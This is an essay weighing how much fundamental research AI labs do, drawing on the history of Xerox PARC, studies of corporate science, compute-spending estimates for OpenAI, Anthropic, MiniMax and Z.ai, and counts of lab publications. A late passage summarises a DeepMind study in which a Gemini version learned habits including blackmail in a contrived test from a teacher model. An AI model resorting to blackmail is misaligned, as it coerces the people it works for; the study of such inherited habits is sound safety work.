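Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970, when it had a near-monopoly on plain-paper copiers and worried that computers would make paper less important. Within a few years, PARC's researchers built the Alto, an early personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display, and developed laser printing and the Ethernet system for connecting computers.

Laser printing became a very large business for Xerox and probably paid for PARC many times over, so Xerox's reputation for wasting PARC's research is not quite fair. But Apple and Microsoft profited most from the graphical interface. Apple's engineers saw PARC's work in 1979, as part of a deal that let Xerox buy Apple shares before the company went public. Xerox's own office computer, the Star, came out in 1981 at about $16,000 and sold poorly. Some of PARC's best people left to found companies, including 3Com,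 which sold Ethernet equipment, and Adobe, which sold printing software.

Nelson's argument about breadth explains the pattern well. A laser printer is similar to a copier, so Xerox already had the factories, sales staff and customers for it. Xerox had much less use for a personal computer. PARC's funding also depended on the copier business, which weakened after Xerox agreed to license its patents in another antitrust settlement in 1975. Japanese companies then took much of the market for small copiers. Xerox turned PARC into a separate subsidiary in 2002 and donated it to SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, in 2023.

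PARC is weaker evidence than Bell Labs that companies do fundamental research. Its most celebrated work was building new kinds of machines and software for the office of the future. This work was highly original, but most of it was applied research. It does show that applied research can be as hard for its sponsor to profit from as fundamental research.

### The retreat from corporate science

Two famous laboratories could be exceptions, but *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), by the economists Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, covers more than 4,000 companies on the US stock market that reported research and development spending and had at least one patent between 1980 and 2006. The economists searched an index of science and engineering journals and conference proceedings and found 452,297 articles with at least one author employed by one of these companies.

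Among companies that published at all, the average number of articles a year fell by about 60 percent over the period, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Much of the fall happened because newer publicly traded companies published little. Within the same firms, the drop was about 20 percent a decade, or 25 percent for firms already publishing in the early 1980s. The number of articles in the most influential quarter of journals fell by about a third, while the number in the least influential quarter hardly changed. IBM published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 a year to 3,626.

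Fewer articles could simply mean more secrecy, which is also an obvious concern in applying this method to AI labs. In 1989, for example, IBM began rewarding its scientists partly for patents, which gave them a reason to write fewer papers. Arora and colleagues had two answers. First, companies that still valued science but had stopped publishing it should have kept paying extra to acquire firms with strong scientific records. In a sample of 26,884 acquisitions, however, the premium associated with a target's publications fell nearly to zero. Second, an earlier draft, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), pointed out that a secretive company should hold back applied work first, because rivals can use it most easily. The firms published fewer articles in basic journals, but not in applied ones.

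These are good arguments for the period they cover. The second depends on applied work being more sensitive than fundamental research. Sutskever's refusal to share his ideas about generalization suggests that this may not be true at AI labs.

The causes of the decline are less certain. Patents went on citing science, and the cited articles were no older than before, so science had not become less useful. Ideas had become easier to buy, because universities licensed more of their discoveries and start-ups turned them into products that large companies could acquire. The 2015 draft also linked the decline to narrower product lines, as Nelson would have predicted, and to competition from Chinese imports. Both links are associations, and the decline began before the largest increase in Chinese trade. The usual explanation, pressure from impatient shareholders, has less support, because privately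 held firms in Europe cut back about as fast as publicly traded ones.

*The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) argues that American companies began doing research when the country's universities were behind the world frontier, so the companies were not just absorbing what academics already knew. For 1945 to 1980, *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a few leading companies from the many that ran laboratories mainly to keep up with outside science. Once universities and start-ups were selling discoveries in a usable form, the companies that had been keeping up needed laboratories less. The leaders, which tended to have more market power and government contracts, kept investing in basic science.

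Large firms' withdrawal from research may have done harm. In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) found that patents now cite novel science less, and that this drop is correlated with the withdrawal. The withdrawal may be partly over, since newer data through 2021 show significant increases in scientific publications by US public companies.

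### How well the comparison fits AI labs

Google DeepMind is the closest match to the old model. Its parent earns large profits from search advertising, and in 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google also has many products in which an unexpected discovery might be useful. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such protected business, so they pay for research with money from investors and from products that a rival may overtake within months. Nelson's reasoning implies that they should do less fundamental research than Google DeepMind, or at least keep it closer to what they sell.

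Research at AI labs also benefits competitors, as it did at earlier industrial laboratories. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model the following year. Google has since profited from the design far more than Xerox did from the graphical interface, but it still helped to create its most important competitor. The episode also supports Cohen and Levinthal's argument that firms need expertise of their own to use outside research, since OpenAI could move quickly only because it already employed people who understood the paper.

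AI labs also hire for scientific reputation, as Bell did. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift of AI talent toward top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of those firms more strongly than a move to a university. This shows that the firms wanted researchers, but the firms could have put them to work on products. The early American pattern has also returned in one respect, in that few universities can afford to train anything close to the labs' largest models.

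A Chinese-language essay in Caixin (2019) argued that this hiring was unlikely to revive corporate research. It predicted that machine learning experts would produce quick gains in areas like auctions and advertising but seldom create whole new markets, and that established companies would still depend on outside inventions. Chatbots have since become a very large new market, so the forecast about new markets was too pessimistic. The forecast about outside inventions was more accurate, since OpenAI was a start-up and Google had bought DeepMind.

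The greatest difference between AI labs and Bell Labs is the pace of competition. AT&T could wait ten years for a better switch because its customers had nowhere else to go, whereas an AI lab that falls a year behind may lose most of its customers. The evidence on Chinese imports doesn't settle how this competition affects research, because cheap imports reduce profits on existing products, while a race to build the best model also rewards whoever finds a better method first. The race probably favors research that produces useful results within a year or two, which can include fundamental work but excludes much of it.

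AI labs can profit from fundamental research more easily than Xerox could, because their research and products usually use the same model. PARC developed a computer, but Xerox sold copiers, so someone had to build a new business before Xerox could profit. In an AI lab, a general finding about how networks learn can go into the next training run and improve everything the company sells. A single product can therefore give the lab much the same benefit that Nelson saw in a broad range of businesses. This gives AI labs a stronger reason than most companies have to pay for fundamental research on neural networks, and also to keep the results to themselves.

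## What spending and compute accounts show

A company can have good reasons to fund fundamental research and still do very little of it. Compute is the labs' largest expense, so the obvious check is how they use it. Outsiders can estimate fairly well how much compute goes to creating models and how much goes to serving customers. But they have no good way to divide the compute used to create models into fundamental research, applied research and development, so most of the figures people quote in this argument are weaker evidence than they seem.

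### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and about $2 billion on inference. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost only about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development compute spending. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, artificial training data, rehearsals for large runs, and models that were still unreleased in early 2025.

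The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw, so the figures for the last quarter were forecasts. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over 'multiple years.'" OpenAI must have spent more than $1 billion on research compute that year, because amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure. With a three-year schedule, research and development would come to $6 billion, and the final runs would be about 8 percent of it. Epoch AI added "training" and "research" together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguished them. None of these weaknesses would make the final runs a large share of the total.

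The $500 million is Epoch AI's own estimate. It covers models that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025, because a lab pays for a model some months before the public sees it. Most of the money went to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which gives a total of roughly $390 million. The remaining $100 million or so went to GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo, the first reasoning models and smaller updates.

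### Pricing a training run

Epoch AI had some evidence about the chips and the duration for GPT-4.5. For most models, analysts have only an estimate of the number of operations, and they convert it into money with a formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{s \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations in the run, $s$ is a chip's theoretical peak speed in operations per second, $u$ is utilization (the fraction of that speed the chip reaches), and $p$ is the price of one chip for one hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the fraction gives the number of chip-hours.

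Suppose a training run needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o. An H100 can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the usual training precision. At 25 percent utilization, it does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ in an hour, so the run takes about 22.5 million chip-hours. On 10,000 chips, it would take about 94 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $45 million.

The answer depends heavily on utilization and price, both of which are uncertain. The table gives the cost of the same run in millions of dollars.

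| Utilization | $1.50 per chip-hour | $2 per chip-hour | $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 56 | 75 | 112 |
| 25% | 34 | 45 | 67 |
| 35% | 24 | 32 | 48 |

The highest figure is almost five times the lowest, even though all the figures assume the same number of operations. In practice, that number is also a guess for most commercial models.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI in 2024 might have been unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, could repeat the exercise for two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Both companies also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs with the formula above.

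| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

As with OpenAI, they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending up to September 2025 with its releases in calendar 2025. The right delay is uncertain, and the choice affects the estimate when a company's spending is growing fast. If the true delay is longer than a quarter, some of the period's money went to final runs of models released after the window, and the estimated share of spending on final runs is too low.

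To estimate the error ranges, they ran the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing new values for utilization, price and any unknown operation counts. They used the same utilization rate and price for all the models in each draw, reasoning that these depend mostly on the state of the market and the technology. This is sensible because independent draws for each model would partly cancel out and make the result look more certain than it is.

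MiniMax's higher figure depends largely on one product, its video generator Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That is a lower bound because they could not also remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the total. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute suppliers but not the company's own machines, so its real share may be somewhat below 12.3 percent.

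The figures also contain two discrepancies. Denain and Wu's main text gives a utilization range of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, but their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. Using the middle of each range, reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much under the appendix's figures. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's research-and-development compute at $142 million for only the first nine months of 2025, almost the same as Denain and Wu's figure for twelve months. One of the two is probably wrong. If the twelve-month total should be higher, MiniMax is closer to the other two companies than it appears.

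Even so, final runs account for a minority of research-and-development compute spending at all three companies under any reasonable assumptions. Their share of the operations is larger than their share of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while jobs fail and people fix bugs. For instance, if experiments used the chips half as efficiently as final runs, a final run with 10 percent of the spending would perform about 18 percent of the operations.

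Denain and Wu also asked whether companies that trail the leaders need fewer experiments because they can learn what works from others. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to train on. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

MiniMax and Z.ai spent a few percent of what OpenAI did and were mostly trying to catch up with known abilities. Yet, like OpenAI, they used most of their research-and-development compute, between three quarters and nine tenths, on something other than final runs. Using a large share of compute for experiments therefore seems to be a normal part of building a competitive model, and it is poor evidence that OpenAI's work was more fundamental than theirs.

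### Between zero and 64 percent

The Epoch AI estimate sets an upper limit on how much of OpenAI's compute could have gone to fundamental research in 2024. The working rule excludes inference for customers and final training runs, which leaves $4.5 billion of the $7 billion, or 64 percent. The figures don't set a lower limit, so the share was somewhere between 0 and 64 percent.

The range is so wide because "experiments" covers both product tuning and attempts to learn why networks generalize. It also covers trials of a large run at a tenth of its size, to check that it will not crash, and large models that a team trains, finds disappointing and drops. Only the work on generalization is clearly fundamental.

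The skeptic in the forum thread raised this objection. They also asked whether "unreleased models" included those still awaiting release, such as GPT-5, and how much trial and error goes into a model like GPT-4.5 before its final training run.

The skeptic was right to be suspicious on the first question, because some of what looks like exploration was early work on the next product. Epoch AI's window closed in March 2025 and GPT-5 came out later that year, so the $4.5 billion includes any money OpenAI spent on GPT-5 in 2024. The second question has no public answer, because Epoch AI estimated only the cost of the final run and OpenAI has not said how many failed or partial runs came before it.

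The skeptic is right that the $4.5 billion should not be read as a research budget in the ordinary sense, but that does not support the figure of 99 percent for products. If only a tenth of the $4.5 billion had gone to fundamental research, that would be $450 million, or about 6 percent of OpenAI's compute spending, and nothing in the accounts makes a tenth less plausible than a fiftieth.

The ceiling also does not measure how scientific a company is. Combining the shares above with Epoch AI's figures for inference gives a ceiling of roughly 61 percent for MiniMax and 84 percent for Z.ai. Z.ai's is the highest mainly because it had so few customers. In the first half of 2025, it spent about $9 million on inference and $183 million on compute for research and development. A company with no product would have a ceiling close to 100 percent even if it did only trial runs.

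Compute may also be a poor measure of how much fundamental research a lab does. Some fundamental work needs huge models, but much theory and interpretability work needs only small ones. A lab could assign a fifth of its researchers to fundamental questions but only a few percent of its chips. Judging by chips alone would lead someone to underrate that lab's interest in science and overrate that of a lab that tested ordinary product changes at enormous scale.

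### Whole-company spending in 2025

A full account of spending also includes salaries. Epoch AI compiled total spending, including pay in shares, for Anthropic and two Chinese companies. The Chinese figures come from the companies' listing documents. The Anthropic figures come from late 2025 reports in The Information, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative."

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
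|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic's compute spending comes to $6.8 billion here, of which 60 percent was for research and development. Epoch AI estimated the inference portion from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue. The total is consistent with figures that Anthropic later filed, which show $4.381 billion of compute and infrastructure spending for the first nine months of 2025. That leaves about $2.4 billion for the last quarter, a plausible increase from about $2 billion in the third.

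The best whole-company figures for OpenAI come from its audited 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, which is an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of compute.

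These headline figures do not separate research from serving customers, but Epoch AI has estimated the split for compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported spending on rented compute as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. That would put R&D compute at about $8 billion, or a quarter of the company's total costs.

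The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research and development thus fell from nearly three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, while the amount rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion. If final training runs still took a tenth of research and development compute, the most that could have gone to fundamental research fell from 64 percent of all compute to about 45 percent, but rose from $4.5 billion to more than $7 billion. The share fell because OpenAI was serving many more customers. These figures don't show whether it did more fundamental research than before.

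OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to compare because they account differently for customers who use their models through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. As Epoch AI explains, Anthropic pays for the chips that serve these customers and records all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20 percent of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models and did not pay for the chips. Those chips may have equaled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including them would lower OpenAI's research-and-development share for 2025 from about 50 percent to about 40 percent. Anthropic's 60 percent already includes such chips, so by this measure Anthropic was probably more research-heavy than OpenAI in 2025, though partly because it had fewer users.

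### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the US public, became available on October 26, and the company updated it several times in November. Its official figures replaced leaked ones. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier, and compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion. The operating loss was $693 million, so total operating costs were about $16.98 billion.

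The trade magazine R&D World put Anthropic's research and development spending for the same six months at $9.74 billion, ahead of Merck, Eli Lilly, Pfizer and other large drug companies. The figure is in a chart linked from Buntz (2026), *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. Adding compute and infrastructure spending brings the total to $18.69 billion, about $1.7 billion more than all of Anthropic's operating costs, so the two categories must overlap by at least that much.

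The most likely explanation is that "compute" describes what Anthropic bought, while "research and development" describes what the spending was for. Renting chips for experiments would then count in both categories. Renting chips to serve customers would count only as compute, and researchers' salaries only as research and development. *Anthropic*, a company profile by Sacra, a firm that studies private businesses, is consistent with this reading. It warns that the compute figure covers more than serving customers, so it shouldn't be used to calculate a profit margin on sales.

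On this reading, the overlap is Anthropic's research-and-development compute. Costs outside research and development came to about $7.24 billion. If all of that had been compute, the other $1.7 billion of compute would have been for research and development, which is 19 percent of total compute spending. But the $7.24 billion also covered salespeople, lawyers and administrators, and each dollar spent on them raises the estimate of research-and-development compute by a dollar. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic also paid its cloud partners a share of sales worth about 8 percent of its revenue. At the same rate, it would have paid them $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic recorded those payments outside both compute and research, research-and-development compute was at least $3 billion, or about a third of the total.

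At the other extreme, the figures alone are consistent with all of the compute going to research and development, which is impossible for a company with so many customers. The true share for 2026 could easily be above or below the 60 percent of 2025, so the filing's main totals don't show whether Anthropic's share is falling as OpenAI's has.

Research and development made up about 57 percent of Anthropic's operating costs, a share that would be remarkably high for most software companies. This is the best available figure for calling Anthropic a research organization, but accountants also count product design and testing as research and development, so the 57 percent could include a great deal of fundamental research or almost none.

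Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 in the filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes most of this loss to the rise in the company's own value rather than to research spending. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, accounting rules made the company record the increase as a cost. It was taking in more cash than it spent.

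*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) repeats this confusion by attributing the third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing. According to Sacra, $21.9 billion of that loss came from revaluing notes and similar instruments, and the operating loss was only $567 million.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose steeply in the third quarter, to $9.86 billion. Sacra's ratios imply about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second. For every dollar it spent on compute, Anthropic took in about $1.40 in the first quarter, $2.08 in the second and $1.72 in the third. Anthropic said its profit margin fell mainly because it had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, so the third-quarter drop in revenue per dollar of compute doesn't necessarily reflect a turn toward research. A big new experiment, a rise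 in chip prices and a price cut for customers would all lower this ratio, so it can't show how much research a lab is doing.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has spent so far. By the November 2 amendment, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, half of it due before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045. The share sale it described on November 17, of about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. The commitments are for capacity, and Anthropic can decide each week whether a rented chip runs experiments or serves customers. It might well use most of the chips for customers, since it needs revenue to pay for them. But the contracts don't show how the chips will be used, even though people who say that nearly all the money in AI is for scaling and products presumably have contracts of this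 size in mind.

People are the other large cost. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports that Anthropic spends more than $100,000 per employee per month. At that rate, 50 researchers would cost about $60 million a year before compute, enough to rent about 3,400 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each. A team that works mostly on theory or small models could easily spend more on salaries than on compute. Such a team would barely show up in a compute account, which is another reason to expect estimates based on chips to miss some fundamental research.

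### The trend, and the case of Google DeepMind

Spending on compute is growing quickly at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic's grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's has been tripling each year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, but there is no comparable public estimate of how it is dividing that compute. If the even split of 2025 continued, research and development would get about $25 billion, five times as much as in 2024.

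On that assumption, even if fundamental research's share of OpenAI's R&D compute fell from 10 percent in 2024 to 3 percent in 2026, spending on it would still rise from $500 million to $750 million. For that spending to fall, the share would have to drop by more than four fifths in two years. That is possible, but it is a stronger claim than saying that most of the new money goes to products.

Google DeepMind is the hardest lab to assess. It has no prospectus, because its costs are part of Google's. Its British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, files public annual accounts, but they leave out the rest of the lab. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind was using the computing power of 1.58 million H100 chips, slightly less than OpenAI's 1.74 million and more than Anthropic's 1.19 million. The 90 percent interval for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because nobody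 outside Google knows how the company divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other businesses.

The estimate also combines leading models with what Epoch AI calls basic AI research, and Epoch AI's analysts are unsure how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's ordinary products. So outsiders know least about the spending of DeepMind, the lab that probably has the best claim to be doing fundamental research.

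Disclosure may improve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how labs allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. The aim was to show what resources go into making models more capable. Measuring how much of the work is fundamental would require sorting the experiments by purpose, project by project, as the OECD recommends. The people who approve chip requests inside a lab could probably do this roughly, since they have to know what each experiment is for.

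## What the labs' publications show

Unlike a bill for computer chips, a published paper describes a particular piece of work, so a reader can judge whether that work is fundamental. Several groups have counted the labs' papers, but mostly to learn who publishes, whose work gets cited and how much of it concerns safety. None sorted the papers into fundamental research, applied research and development. Their figures are therefore only indirect evidence on the question, and they exclude work the labs haven't published.

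### Ways of sorting papers

The easiest way to sort papers is by where they appeared. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined who wrote 171,394 papers from 57 prestigious computer science conferences. It found that large technology firms and elite universities had both increased their presence at the major AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, began its unexpected rise. A conference's name is a fair sign of a paper's quality but a poor sign of the type of research, because the same conference will accept both a proof about why networks learn and a method for training them 5 percent faster.

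Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has an older method for this problem. In the 1970s Francis Narin and colleagues gave each biomedical journal a "research level" from 1 to 4. Level 1 was clinical observation, level 2 a mix of observation and investigation, level 3 clinical investigation, and level 4 basic research. Every paper took the level of its journal, so the average level of a company's papers indicated how basic its published work was. Later versions score each paper separately, using the words in its title and abstract and the works it cites. The evidence that US companies cut back on publishing in basic journals but not in applied ones depends on a similar journal classification.

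Research levels suit medicine, where papers about molecules use different words from papers about patients, but AI papers use much the same words whatever their purpose. A study of why rewards change a model's behavior and an attempt to raise its coding score both mention models, rewards and benchmarks (standard tests). An average level also hides how a lab's papers are spread across the levels. A lab with 50 papers at level 1 and 50 at level 4 averages 2.5, as does a lab with 50 at level 2 and 50 at level 3, although the second lab has published no basic research.

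In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model," "transformer" and "GPT" to find papers on generative AI. They had an OpenAI model decide which papers concerned safety and reliability, and sort those into eight categories. This is a sensible way to sort thousands of papers by topic, but it would work less well for telling fundamental from applied research. Authors write abstracts partly to impress reviewers, so a proposed application or a grand theoretical claim may take up a larger share of the abstract than of the research.

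Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper. General results tend to attract citations, but so do useful datasets and descriptions of popular models. A technical report on a chatbot can receive thousands of citations from people who only tested the chatbot.

Of these methods, only reading each paper could apply the working rule properly. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers by hand, mostly from titles and abstracts, and used a language model to check their choices. Someone could estimate the fundamental share of a lab's whole output by sorting a random sample the same way. If 30 of 100 sampled papers were fundamental, the true share would probably be between 21 and 39 percent. Borderline papers would be a bigger problem than sampling error, since two careful readers could easily disagree about 20 of the 100.

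### Industry's share of AI research

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argue that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers (introduced on the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's page *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*). They report that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

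The gap between 38 and 96 percent suggests that companies came to dominate scaling long before publishing. Even the 38 percent overstates industry's role in publishing, because a paper by nine professors and one Google engineer counts as an industry paper. But Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued that AI has no division of labor in which universities do the basic research and companies apply it, because the applied models that companies use also advance basic research. They gave the transformer as an example and, like Stokes, placed such work in Pasteur's quadrant.

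A handful of companies produce most of the industry papers in these counts. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that Google's researchers produced nearly one in seven of industry's AI papers, while 160 companies outside the leaders had a median of two papers each and an average of nine. An industry-wide trend can therefore reflect a policy change at Google, and it gives little idea of what a small lab such as Anthropic does.

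Companies also work on fewer subjects than universities do. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measures the variety of topics in AI preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. Variety grew as deep learning spread to new uses, then stopped growing and perhaps began to fall. Private companies concentrated more than other organizations on techniques for the digital economy, such as language processing, computer vision and information retrieval. The field-wide trend held when the researchers changed how they identified AI papers and grouped them into topics.

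One simple measure of variety is the chance that two randomly chosen papers are on different topics. If four topics each have a quarter of the papers, the chance is 75 percent. If one topic has 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, it drops to 48 percent. Such a drop would concern anyone who thinks progress will need an approach that is now unfashionable. It doesn't show that the work has become less fundamental, since a lab can study one kind of network in depth.

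Sorting papers by their authors' employers misses research that a company funds elsewhere. If a lab funds a professor's theory project, most counts credit only the university. Such counts can therefore understate how much fundamental research the labs finance, though perhaps not by much, since grants to professors are small next to the labs' own budgets. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) instead classified papers by their funding. It reports that papers with Big Tech money were also more insular and had a larger bias toward recent work.

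### Papers by company

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, compared 23 companies for Epoch AI, using 66,175 publications from 2010 to mid-2023. Google and Microsoft had the most papers and the most citations. OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had the most citations per paper. DeepMind, counted separately from the rest of Google, had 47 citations per author, compared with 26 for Microsoft. Anthropic was too new to include. The researchers used the OpenAlex catalog, which had so little on OpenAI that they added 82 works by hand.

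They also traced the methods used in the ten largest language models with public documentation. Methods from Google outside DeepMind, including the transformer, appeared most often. OpenAI's appeared about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's. This measure is more informative than a count of papers because it counts ideas that other people adopted. But it covers only ideas that went into language models, and it gives clever engineering the same weight as a deep discovery. It would also leave out a good theory of why those models work if nobody needed the theory to build one.

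Strauss and colleagues have more recent figures, which cover January 2020 to March 2025 and include Anthropic. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations.

| | Citations per paper | Generative AI papers, adjusted | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
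| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Six US universities | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

OpenAI's total is about one paper a month and, like Anthropic's, includes research blog posts. Both companies publish very little research for their size and influence. Their average citations per paper are high, but a single paper can change an average considerably. OpenAI's citation count omits the main paper on InstructGPT, the 2022 model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, so adding it would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to about 480.

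The study's totals also don't match. It reports 9,439 papers, but its breakdown gives 6,104 for the universities and 2,157 for the companies, which add up to 8,261. The difference of 1,178 is exactly the number of safety papers, so either the row for "all" papers leaves them out or the headline total counts them twice. Double counting seems more likely, because dividing the credit among authors reduced the sample by about two fifths, which fits a starting total of 8,261 better. The discrepancy makes little difference to the comparison between companies.

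Few of the companies' papers deal with how their products affect people. Using keywords, Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the corporate papers covered subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, medical or financial uses, and false statements by models, compared with 6 percent of university papers. They reasonably regard this as a serious gap in safety research. It also means the published record is a biased sample of what the companies do. A company that sells a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people surely studies how they use it, but it has commercial and legal reasons to keep the results private.

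### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and their rivals

Google DeepMind has the broadest published mix of the three labs, including work on language models, game-playing systems, protein structures, weather forecasting and the behavior of groups of AI agents. In 2022 its researchers published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. Under the working rule, that study was fundamental research for the same reasons as the earlier scaling-law papers. The table's count of 969 papers covers all of Google, so it is too high for DeepMind alone. It also understates everything that Google's researchers publish, because the keyword search would miss much of DeepMind's science.

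Some of DeepMind's explanatory work never becomes a formal paper. In June 2026 its interpretability team posted an informal update, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026). In post-training, engineers often train a model on answers written by another model, the teacher. Removing answers that show a bad habit often does surprisingly little to stop the new model from learning it. The team studied three habits in a version of Gemini. For two of them, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, the teacher was the main cause. Having a different teacher answer a small set of prompts removed the habit, while deleting those prompts did not.

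Filtering is an ordinary engineering task, but Engels and Nanda tried to find out why filters fail instead of just looking for one that worked, so their work was closer to Langmuir's than to Edison's. They say they still don't know exactly which features of the data carry the habits over. A count restricted to conference papers would miss their post, as would a search of titles for the usual keywords.

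OpenAI's publications have shifted toward reports on its own models. Its early papers on scaling laws, GPT-3 and training from human feedback gave other researchers methods they could use. Much of what it publishes now is evaluations and system cards. A system card accompanies a new model and describes how the company tested it for dangerous abilities, deception and other faults. System cards can be long and valuable to outsiders, but they mostly report product testing. Designing a new evaluation is usually applied research. In 2025, for example, OpenAI built a test of how well AI agents could reproduce published machine learning papers.

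Strauss and colleagues did not count system cards. Including them would have raised OpenAI's publication count but lowered the share of its publications that could be fundamental. Exceptions to the trend include a 2025 mathematical account, which OpenAI researchers helped to write, of why language models confidently state falsehoods. It is fundamental by the working rule because the explanation applies to language models in general. The mathematics that OpenAI's models now produce is a separate matter because it adds to another field.

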